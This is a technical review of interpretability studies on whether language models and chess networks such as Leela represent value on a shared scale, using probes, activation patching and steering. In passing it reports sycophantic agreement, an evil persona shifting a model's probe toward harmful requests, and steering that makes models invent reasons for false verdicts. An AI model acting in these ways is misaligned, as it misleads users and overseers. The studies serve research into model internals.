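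To test whether reasoning depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing a random 1% left accuracy at 77.0%, and zeroing activations known for dominating measures of similarity lowered it only to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%.

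The same ablation in layer 2 did little harm to factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

The length of the answers could also explain the difference. Suppose the ablation gives each sentence a 3% chance of going wrong. A 25-sentence solution would then be free of errors only 47% of the time, compared with 97% for a one-sentence answer. The neurons could be important for writing any long text, whether or not they represent value. Measuring the damage on a long task that needs no judgment of success, such as copying a document, would help separate these explanations.

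Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They note that training the probe on different solutions might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with unusually large activations. They didn't test open-ended writing, where success is hard to define. They say an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

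The clearest use of the neurons so far is to estimate confidence. Before a model starts its answer, they predict whether the answer will be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence.

### Confidence in one course of action

The value neurons predict whether the coming answer will be correct, and the value axis tracks whether the current approach seems to be working. Neither study measures a separate score for each answer or approach the model could try next.

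Such a value can still cover very different situations. Jiang and colleagues read the axis just before Qwen replied to real users' prompts. Requests to extract data from a text had some of the highest readings, and "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest. A state value puts different states on one scale but doesn't rank the actions within each state. Chess networks with two heads output that ranking separately as a policy, which has no scale across states.

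A model could backtrack without comparing the value of continuing with the value of starting again. It could use a simple cutoff, changing course whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 0.4. If it did compare, the switching point would depend on the alternative. The model should abandon an approach worth 0.5 when another method is worth 0.6, but continue with an approach worth 0.3 when the best alternative is worth only 0.2. Neither study varied the alternative in this way.

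A program outside the model can turn this kind of confidence into a ranking. In the experiment with four candidate paragraphs, Xu and colleagues' most successful program used a second probe, trained to predict how much each paragraph changes the chance of success:

change = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before it)

All four candidate paragraphs follow the same text, so V before the paragraph is the same for each, and the paragraph with the largest change in V leads to the state with the highest value. Choosing by this probe raised average accuracy from 66.1% with random choice to 72.3%, although the researchers used whichever layer worked best.

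This method works the same way as a chess player that uses state values. The model writes out four possible next states, and the program compares them. When the model works alone, it writes one paragraph and continues, so the improvement doesn't show that the model compares options internally.

### Measurements that separate the encodings

A researcher can tell the encodings apart by changing what the options are worth. For example, an agent might choose between three doors with 2, 1 and 0 coins behind them. The table shows what happens to each quantity under the soft-optimal identity with a temperature of 1.

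| Change | Action values | State value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 2.41 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Add 5 coins behind every door | 7, 6, 5 | 7.41 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Swap the coins behind the first two doors | 1, 2, 0 | 2.41 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |
| Add 1 coin behind the third door | 2, 1, 1 | 2.55 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |

Swapping the coins behind two doors reverses their action values but leaves the state value unchanged, so it shows whether a probe reads more than the state value. Adding the same number of coins behind every door shows whether the network represents the level of the action values or only their differences. A network that represents only differences would choose correctly in both cases, but its scores would not change when the coins were added.

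Researchers also need to score a probe for action values separately within each state. Suppose winning chances in chess vary between positions with a standard deviation of 25 points, while the moves within a position vary by only 3. A probe that gives every move its position's average would have an R² of 625/634, or 0.99, but it couldn't rank the moves within any position. Subtracting each position's average from both the predictions and the true values would lower its R² to zero. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing actions available in the same state. It reports that relative action values were decodable in language model agents but did not always determine which action the agent chose.

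To test whether a network ranks options by predicting the next state, a researcher can change where the actions lead. Suppose an agent has learned that the left door leads to a red room worth 5 coins and the right door to a blue room worth 2. The researcher then tells it that the doors have swapped destinations. The rooms are worth the same as before, so a network that predicts the next room and looks up its value should immediately switch to the right door, while a network that uses stored action values should keep choosing the left one.

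As in the revaluation test, the network should answer without written reasoning, because the reasoning could supply the missing prediction. Even a switch to the right door would be ambiguous, since a language model might adjust its action values directly after reading about the corridors. To resolve this, the researcher could find where the network represents the room behind each door and swap the two representations, so that the left door is again paired with the red room and the right door with the blue one. If the network ranks the doors by the rooms it predicts, it should go back to choosing the left door.

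## Value heads and probes in chess and Go networks

Strong chess and Go networks usually output both a state value and a policy, so researchers can ask whether a network uses one to produce the other. They have studied Leela Chess Zero most closely, partly because its tokens correspond to board squares.

### Two heads on one trunk

The version of Leela in most of these studies has 15 transformer layers and about 109 million parameters. The layers form a shared trunk that feeds both the value head and the policy head.

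The policy head scores a move using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. In the related networks of *Chessformer*, the head converts the activations at each square into two lists of numbers, q for leaving the square and k for landing on it. Apart from a constant factor, the score of a move from square i to square j is

q_i · k_j

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The head then exponentiates the scores of the legal moves and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities. The value head averages the activations over all 64 squares and converts the average into chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

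Leela was trained on games it played against itself, with a search program choosing the moves. The search gives more visits to moves that the policy head favors and to moves that lead to positions the value head rates highly. The policy head learns to predict how the search divided its visits, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The policy head's training target therefore comes from a comparison of values, but the search program made that comparison, and the policy head may have learned to reproduce the outcome without comparing values itself.

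A value head by itself is weak evidence of a shared scale. The developers built and trained it, so the trunk has to contain information about who is winning, but the value of a position alone doesn't rank the moves. The policy and value heads don't receive each other's output, so nothing in the design makes the policy head use information about value.

The policy and value heads are consistent with each other on average. A position's value should equal the average of the values after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues checked this on those of their puzzles where an intermediate layer ranked a winning move first but the final output did not. The weighted average was 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The winning move contributes more than half of that average, because the policy gives it a probability of 16.9% and it leads to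 a 75.7% chance of winning (0.169 × 0.757 = 0.128).

The two heads could agree in this way without either using the other. Both learned from the same games, and a value head has to account for the wins that players miss to predict results accurately.

One of these puzzles shows how far the policy can differ from the values of the next positions. The winning move sacrifices a rook by capturing on g4.

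| Move | Policy at layer 10 | Final policy | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 88.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

The last column comes from running the value head separately on the position after each move. If the policy head had compared moves using similar values, the capture would have ranked first by a wide margin.

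*Chessformer* reports a gap between picking moves by policy and by value, as Ruoss and colleagues did. A network with 191 million parameters solved 93.5% of puzzles by policy and 97.2% by value. An older convolutional network of about the same size solved 82.1% by policy and 92.5% by value. Switching from policy to value removed a little under 60% of the mistakes for both networks, so the stronger network's policy was no closer to its values in relative terms.

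### Early studies of AlphaZero and Leela Zero

McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes at different layers and stages of AlphaZero's training to predict values from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. These values included individual terms, such as material, mobility and king safety, and the total evaluation of the position. The probes could predict many of these values.

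McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the pieces on the board. As training went on, the fitted weights approached the conventional piece values. AlphaZero's value output thus weighs different pieces in common units. But those units apply to features of a position, so the finding doesn't show whether AlphaZero's policy scores a capture and a quiet move in common units.

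Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, an open-source Go network that is separate from Leela Chess Zero. Du analyzed the weights of the policy and value heads and found that the network stores information about the board's value in checkerboard patterns and information about the probability of passing along the top edge of the board. Analyzing the weights shows what the value head reads, whereas a probe may pick up a quantity that is only correlated with it. The checkerboard patterns would also have been hard to guess, since they have no obvious meaning in Go. However, the analysis concerns how the network evaluates the board, which again leaves open how it chooses a move.

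### Looking ahead along one line of play

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's policy depends on moves further ahead. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move.

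For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly in a way that hurt Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

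In Leela, attention head 12 of layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

Information about a later move therefore influences the choice of the first one. Leela could do this without scoring the line of play. Jenner and colleagues say they studied a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several, a process one might call search. Their puzzles are also poorly suited to studying comparison, because each has only one winning move.

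### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for positions in which Leela's policy is split between two lines. The policy had to give each line's first move a probability of at least 30% and each later move at least 70%. The two lines also had to use different squares. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met these and several other conditions, and the four groups Cruz reports contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

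The two lines of play begin with moves A and B. Patching the square where B lands consistently raised the odds of A. Patching the square of the third move in B's line often did too, and the same happened with the lines reversed. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines of play.

The increase for A doesn't show that Leela compares the lines inside the trunk, because probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's exponentiated score and changes nothing else, the probability of A rises to

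0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225 + 0.10) = 0.58

The result still shows that information about the third move in B's line supports B. To find out whether it also changes A's score, an experimenter could compare A with the uninvolved moves. In this example, A is 4.5 times as likely as all of them together, both before and after patching. If that ratio had changed, the patch would have affected more than B's score.

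Head 12 of layer 12 seems to carry information backward within each of the two lines of play, but not between them. This fits a network that scores lines in parallel and compares them only when it converts the scores into probabilities at the end. It also fits a collection of heuristics that each raise the score of one move.

Different components matter in different positions. Head 12 of layer 12 is more important when a line ends in checkmate, while head 17 of the same layer is more important when it doesn't. This specialization could reflect separate heuristics or a shared evaluator that takes inputs from specialized parts. A good test would be whether Leela correctly weighs a line that gives checkmate against one that wins material. Cruz's two-line experiment can't be used to test this because it excluded puzzles whose solution is checkmate.

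Cruz also found signs that Leela processes information about moves up to the seventh, though much more weakly than for the third. Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When safety outweighs a winning line

Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from every layer of Leela by switching off the contributions of later layers and applying the policy head to what remained. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves barely correlates with the final ranking, and agreement rises sharply only in the last few layers. This is evidence against the idea that Leela scores every move early and then only refines the scores, although the policy head may decode the middle layers inaccurately because it wasn't trained on them.

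Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on puzzles where Leela's final output drops the winning move, and found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average when the researchers ran it on these puzzles.

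They suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the winning moves. To measure it, they took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8 and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

average change = Σ π(m) × (concept after m − concept before m)

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, the average change is 7 − 6 = 1 point. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. With the same setting, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before.

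A network that prefers safe moves could still use a shared scale, because safety can be one term in every move's score. But if the scale measured the chance of winning, a forced checkmate should outweigh any amount of safety, and 45.6% of the dropped solutions end in checkmate. Look-ahead may give too weak a signal in these positions, or Leela may never convert safety and forced wins into the same units. Steering reduces the weight on safety, so it would help in either case.

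### Value features and parallel pathways

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer and stronger version of Leela. For each attention and feed-forward block, they trained a substitute that builds its output from a few *features*, which are directions in activation space that tend to have a recognizable meaning. Each substitute has 16,384 features, and only 30 are active on any one square.

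Two features in the last layer track the position's value. One is active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. This description fits 89.9% of the high-value feature's sampled activations, but the feature is active in only 41.6% of the cases the description covers. For the low-value feature, the figures are 83.1% and 77.7%.

A feature with the same strength on every square can't tell the policy head which move is good. Suppose it adds a to every list q and b to every list k. In a head like the one in *Chessformer*, the score of a move becomes

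(q_i + a) · (k_j + b) = q_i · k_j + q_i · b + a · k_j + a · b

The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels when the head converts scores into probabilities. The two middle terms can still change the ranking, for example by favoring cautious moves in winning positions. The policy head would then be using the position's value without comparing the values of moves.

Lin and colleagues also traced the features behind individual moves. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the move's probability changed. They called the most influential features and the links between them the move's *reasoning pathway*. For the two most probable moves in a position, they compared the top 100 features of each, dividing the number of features found in both sets by the number found in either. The last column below converts their averages into an approximate number of shared features.

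| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by more than 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The pathways also had little influence on each other. In positions with one clear favorite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves largely in parallel.

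BT4 could run one evaluation function on several landing squares at once, so parallel pathways are compatible with a shared evaluator. Lin and colleagues identify each feature in their case study by its number and its square. If the overlap measure does the same, it counts a feature that supports one move at h7 and another at g7 as two different features. Comparing the feature numbers alone would show whether the pathways use the same features on different squares.

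Some of the separation may also arise because probabilities must sum to one. When two moves share nearly all the probability, a feature that raises one must lower the other. If a pathway contains only features that support its move, the two moves' pathways can hardly overlap. This would help explain why the overlap was lowest in positions with a clear favorite. Measuring each feature's effect on the scores before they become probabilities would avoid the problem.

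In one position that Lin and colleagues examined in detail, White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. Such failures are rare, as BT4 solves 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move.

The score of the checkmating move depends on relevant facts, such as whether the opponent can recapture. One feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation onto h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

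But the move's probability also depends on White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate. Removing that pawn from the board raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect. The scores before conversion into probabilities show where the change came from:

| Move | Score with the g2 pawn | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
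| Queen takes on h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.59 |
| Pawn takes on g7 | 2.26 | −2.29 |

Most of the change is in the pawn capture's score. Lin and colleagues interpret this as BT4 overvaluing defense, with the g2 pawn making White's position look secure and biasing the network toward conservative moves. If the scores measured only the chance of winning, checkmate should score highest with or without the g2 pawn, unless the pawn capture also wins, in which case the two scores could be almost equal. Running the value head on the position after each move would help settle this.

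### The dispute over learned search

Soon after the look-ahead results appeared in 2024, a critic argued that Leela might only have learned patterns that span several moves. A network can learn that a knight sacrifice often works when a rook can reach a certain square, without following the moves that make it work. Patching the rook's future square would disrupt either a pattern like this or a search. A search algorithm should generalize better to unusual positions than learned patterns, since the network needs to have seen many versions of each pattern.

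The critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from the positions in ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela's policy found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a player who calculates each move.

The critic also compared the policy and value heads. A player who picks a move because it leads to checkmate should also expect to win. Yet in the checkmate problems, the value head's average estimate of White's chance of winning was only about 40% when the policy found the right move, and about 30% when it didn't. When White was far enough behind in material, the average fell to zero even for problems that Leela solved. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but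 accepted that look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

One of the look-ahead researchers replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often picked the first move because it looked natural, without detecting why the move won. The look-ahead study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The researcher also thought it plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns.

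Later measurements support the reply about the lucky finds. Sandmann and colleagues used the same kind of filter and found that the value head's average estimated chance of winning was 63.0% on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 21.6% on those where it dropped the solution. The gap is about 41 points, compared with about 10 in the composed problems. The solved and dropped puzzles may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that finding the move caused the higher estimate.

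A moderate estimate also doesn't prove that Leela missed the win. Suppose the policy gives the winning move a probability of 50%, the value head gives an 80% chance of winning after that move, and every other move loses. By the weighted average described earlier, the position is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The policy ranks the winning move first, and 40% is the right estimate for a player who misses that move half the time.

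Whether Leela searches is a separate question from whether it has a shared scale. Even without search, its learned patterns could all give moves scores in the same units. A search could also work without scoring anything, by following lines of play until it found a checkmate and then playing the first move of that line.

### A direct test across moves

The Leela studies give good evidence that support for several moves builds up in parallel. In the last layers, most of this support is at the squares the policy head reads. The policy head's final scores are not in themselves evidence of a shared scale, and none of these studies has identified an earlier quantity that measures how good a move is on the same scale for captures and quiet moves. The dropped checkmates suggest that if Leela has such a quantity, it isn't simply the value head's estimate of the next position.

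An experiment could look for a shared scale in positions with three plausible moves that have no squares in common. Suppose A is a capture, B is a weaker capture and C is some other move. The experimenter gets each move's value by running the value head on the position after that move, then subtracts the position's average from each value. Next, the experimenter trains a linear probe to predict these differences for captures from the activations at their landing squares. The probe's weights give a direction for steering.

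The next step is to add this direction at B's landing square in small increments until the policy switches from A to B. Repeating this over many pairs of captures shows how large B's predicted advantage must be for the policy to switch. This threshold may not be exactly zero, because the policy head learned to predict visits rather than chances of winning.

The experimenter then replaces B with a quiet pawn move and repeats the steering without retraining the probe. If Leela scores captures and quiet moves on the same scale, the pawn move should overtake A at the same predicted advantage as a capture did. If Leela scores them in different units, the switch should come at a different predicted advantage. If Leela doesn't use the direction to score quiet moves at all, no reasonable amount of steering should cause a switch.

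Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to check that the odds of A against C stay the same as the experimenter raises B's score. If they change, the steering is affecting more than B. The second is to compare captures and quiet moves that land on the same squares in different positions, because the policy head may weight some squares more strongly than others.

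## Testing whether one probe works across different kinds of options

If a language model scores mathematics tasks and fiction tasks on the same scale, a probe trained to predict value only on mathematics tasks should also predict the value of fiction tasks. If the model encodes value differently for each type, the probe should fail. Success on option types absent from training is called transfer. Neuroscientists run a similar test on people, using decoders trained on brain scans.

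Suppose a model has two activations, and the first holds the value of every task. A probe trained on mathematics tasks will use that activation and work equally well on fiction. Now suppose each type of task has its own activation, which is zero for the other type, as in the earlier example of a network that never converts between its scales. A probe trained on mathematics tasks will give the fiction activation no weight, so it will predict the same value for every fiction task.

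Researchers often train the probe on every type of option but one and test it on the type left out. This gives the probe more data but makes the test easier to pass. A model might encode its scores one way for all creative writing and another way for all technical work. A probe trained on thirteen topics could then succeed on fiction because those topics included other creative writing. A probe trained only on mathematics would fail on fiction, which would reveal the difference.

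### Why correlation is not enough

Most studies measure transfer by the Pearson correlation between a probe's readings and the true values. As *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* notes, this measure ignores scale and shift, so it stays the same if we halve every reading or add 10 to each. This is harmless within one option type, but when we compare types, we want to know whether the scale and shift are the same.

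Suppose a probe predicts the values of type A options correctly but halves the values of type B options. It still ranks the type B options perfectly, and its predictions for them have a correlation of 1 with their true values. But it scores a type B option worth 6 as 3, below a type A option worth 4.

A probe can have a high correlation across both types pooled together and still put many mixed pairs (one option of each type) in the wrong order. Suppose the values in each type follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 1, and two probes order all options correctly within each type. If the first probe halves the values of type B options, its pooled correlation is 0.95, but it gets 10% of mixed pairs wrong. If the second adds 1 to the value of every type B option, its pooled correlation is 0.89, and it gets 26% of mixed pairs wrong.

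The decisive test is therefore choice between mixed pairs. A researcher trains the probe on type A only, then checks whether the option with the higher reading is the one the network picks when it chooses between an A and a B. To find the source of any errors, the researcher can fit a line for each type:

value = offset + slope × reading

If both types share a scale, the same line should fit both. For the probe that halves the scores of type B options, the fitted slope is 1 for type A and 2 for type B, and the offset is 0 for both.

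The values in this formula have to come from choices that include mixed pairs. A utility model fitted to type B choices alone has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the slope and offset for type B can't be compared with those for type A.

### What can imitate transfer

A probe can also pass the test by detecting something other than value that the two types have in common.

| What the probe may detect | Why it could transfer | Control |
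|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | Pleasant words occur in options of every type | Keep the text fixed and change what the option is worth |
| Salience | Vivid options stand out in every type | Ask which option the network would drop, as well as which it would take |
| Familiarity | The network may favor whatever was common in its training | Use new options with meaningless names, assigned at random |
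| Difficulty | The network may favor tasks it can complete | Compare options with similar measured success rates |
| Agreement with the user | The prompt may reveal what the user wants | Have the user favor the option the network likes less |

Positive wording is a serious concern because even networks that make no choices can separate good from bad. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) built a positive–negative axis in CLIP's image encoder from about 450 emotional pictures. Positions along this axis correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of 11,811 other images. A direction like this could work across many kinds of options without influencing any choice.

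The experiment with two meaningless zones in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, described earlier, controls for both familiarity and wording. The zones had random labels, and in one version the model wrote its passages about them before any steering, so the steering could not affect the words. The steering still affected the choice in five of seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

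Salience matters most in steering experiments. Suppose steering a fiction task makes a model pick it more often. If the steering raised the task's value, the model should also pick it less often when asked which task to drop. If the steering only made the task more noticeable, the model should pick it more often both when asked which task to do and when asked which to drop.

A probe could work across different kinds of options because it tracks how difficult the model expects them to be. Jiang and colleagues found that a single axis in Qwen3-8B tracks confidence across several domains. If a model prefers tasks it expects to complete, a probe for expected success would predict its choices in both mathematics and fiction.

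A probe meant to measure the value of a task may instead pick up agreement with the user, because researchers often read such probes at or near the prompt's final token. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's stated opinion enters the activations at the final token in early layers, through a small number of attention heads.

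*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic from genuine agreement by using an external standard, such as the correct answer to 18 − 12. Preferences have no correct answer, but the model's choice when the user expresses no opinion can serve as the standard. The most informative cases are those where the user favors the other option and the model keeps its original choice. A probe for value should still score the model's choice higher, while a probe for agreement should score the user's higher. Flattery may need its own control, because *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from rating the user's contribution too highly.

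### A preference probe on unseen topics

Gilg and colleagues ran the most thorough transfer test on a language model's own choices. Their 6,000 tasks came from five sources: real ChatGPT conversations, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put values in conflict. They gave the model two tasks at a time, let it choose one to complete, and used these choices to estimate a utility for each task. They also used a language model to sort the tasks into 14 topics.

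They then trained a probe on 13 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. On a held-out pool of 4,000 tasks, the correlation between probe readings and utilities for Gemma-3-27B was 0.867 when training included all topics and 0.834 when it excluded the tested topic. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872. The probes outperformed the strong text encoder mentioned earlier by a wider margin when the tested topic was excluded from training.

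So most of what these probes learned applies to new topics. Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all 14 topics before calculating the correlation, so a wrong offset for one topic would have lowered it. But by the earlier arithmetic, a pooled correlation can be this high even when the probe gets many mixed pairs wrong. A probe that only detects harmful requests can also produce a high correlation, as shown earlier. The utilities came from choices between tasks of all kinds, so calculating a slope and offset for each unseen topic would be meaningful and would test the shared scale more directly.

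Gemma's activations could also outperform the text encoder because they capture tasks in more detail. A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If activations contain the model's own valuation, each model's activations should predict its own preferences best.

### The same tasks under different preferences

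Gilg and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing what the model prefers while keeping the tasks fixed. In one experiment, they put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt. One version ended with an interest, such as a fascination with talks on AI, and the other with a dislike of the same thing. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the final sentence changed the probe's reading. The task that matched the interest came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

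A probe that detects whether a task agrees with the prompt might also pass that test, so prompts with conflicting preferences are more informative. For example, a prompt might include a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, without specifying which matters more, and the task might be a mathematics problem about cheese. With prompts like this, changes in the probe's readings still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

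The reversal under an evil persona, described earlier, is the most striking result of this kind, but it depended on the model and on where the researchers read the probe. They tested 500 pairs of requests, each request followed by a response that carried it out. At the end of the response, Gemma's probe went from scoring the harmful version 4.52 points lower to scoring it 1.15 points higher, while the text encoder's gap only narrowed, from 3.23 points to 1.01. When the researchers read Gemma's probe at the end of the request instead, or used Qwen at either position, the gap narrowed without a clear reversal.

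For a broader test, the researchers wrote prompts for six characters: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist (the evil persona), and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured the utilities of all seven personas, including the default assistant, and tried the assistant's probe on activations recorded under each prompt.

If the probe only predicted what the assistant likes, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. It did better for all six personas. For example, the sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities but 0.24 with the probe's readings. Probes trained on the other personas also beat this baseline in every pairing, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

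The transfer had clear limits:

- Across pairs of the six characters, a probe's readings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing, but 0.67 with those of the persona used to train the probe.
- The slacker's probe predicted its own persona best of all but transferred worst. The slacker likes quick, easy tasks, so this probe may mostly have been reading length or difficulty.
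- When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, transfer almost vanished. The correlation was −0.10 from the assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. Yet on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters.

Persona transfer shows that the probe detects more than fixed features of a task. It compares different preferences over the same tasks, so it doesn't test whether mathematics and fiction share a scale. We also can't check whether the probe's slope and offset match across personas, because each persona's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit.

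### Steering choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer Gemma's choices in 150 pairs of tasks. At layer 23, they added the direction to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, then repeated this with the roles and the order reversed. At the strongest setting they report, 6% of the activations' typical size, the model chose the task whose activations had the direction added about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

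Steering worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. It also overrode personas. Under the evil prompt, the model chose the harmless task when the researchers steered toward it, so the direction doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out salience as an explanation.

Williams calls this the strongest evidence so far of something close to a common currency that drives a language model's choices, but warns that a shared format for value is not enough unless the model uses it to compare options. Williams also reviews a study by Han and colleagues in which an axis derived from rewards in a maze game also tracked success on mathematics problems, but the researchers didn't find a separate value for each available action.

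Gilg and colleagues' steering acts on individual options, but it doesn't show that the options are scored on a shared scale. A push strong enough to decide nearly every choice would do so even if harmful and harmless tasks had different scales. A better test would use small pushes and measure how large a difference in utility each one can overcome. If the scale is shared, a given push should overcome the same difference whether the two tasks are of the same type or one is harmful and the other harmless.

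When only one of two harmless tasks was steered, lowering its score controlled the choice completely, but raising it helped only a little. If the model simply subtracted one score from the other, raising the first task's score would have the same effect as lowering the second's by the same amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks so highly that their scores can't rise much further.

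Steering also depended on the layer, and worked from about layer 17 to layer 26. In the earlier write-up, steering with a direction from layer 31 shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points on closely matched tasks. The failed attempt to steer Qwen was a pilot that covered six layers but only ten pairs of tasks.

A patching experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests what happens in Gemma after the steering window. They replaced the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn with those from a prompt listing the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice in about 84% of cases. The rate was still about 75% when they renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, but it fell to 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The activations at the marker therefore seem to encode both which task the model prefers and that task's position. Patching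 one layer at a time had the strongest effect at layers 28 to 34. By then, the activations may hold the result of comparing the tasks, not just the tasks' scores.

### One dimension for good and true

A probe trained on preferences might respond to anything the model accepts, including true statements. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that one dimension underlies judgments of both preference and truth. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which the model's activations just before its answers varied most across statements. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and the statements' positions along it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.89.

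Steering along the direction also affected other kinds of judgment. It changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative, and it influenced choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, readings along the direction correlated at 0.995 with readings along a separate axis for that task. Lu and colleagues call the direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

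The evidence for assent is stronger than the evidence for truth. In seven of eight models, the alphabet results tracked the model's own answers better than the correct ones. In the smallest model, which was right 69% of the time, the AUROC was 0.999 for its own answers and 0.719 for the correct ones. Steering could also make models generate made-up reasons for a false verdict, such as the claim that "i" comes before "h".

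The evidence for value is harder to interpret, because value and assent nearly always occur together in these tasks. For instance, the model supports a policy it considers good. The word choices are the best evidence for value because they contain no claim to accept, although "correct" also expresses assent. A researcher could separate the two by asking whether a word is unpleasant. The right answer for "loss" is yes, so the probe's output should rise if it measures assent and fall if it measures value.

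The high correlations also don't show that the model uses a single direction. Suppose true statements have activations of 1 and 1, and false statements have −1 and −1. If one probe reads only the first activation and another reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular but their readings match perfectly. In Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity between the main direction and the alphabet axis was 0.64, much lower than the 0.995 correlation between their readings. Two random directions would have a similarity near 0, so these two overlap but aren't identical.

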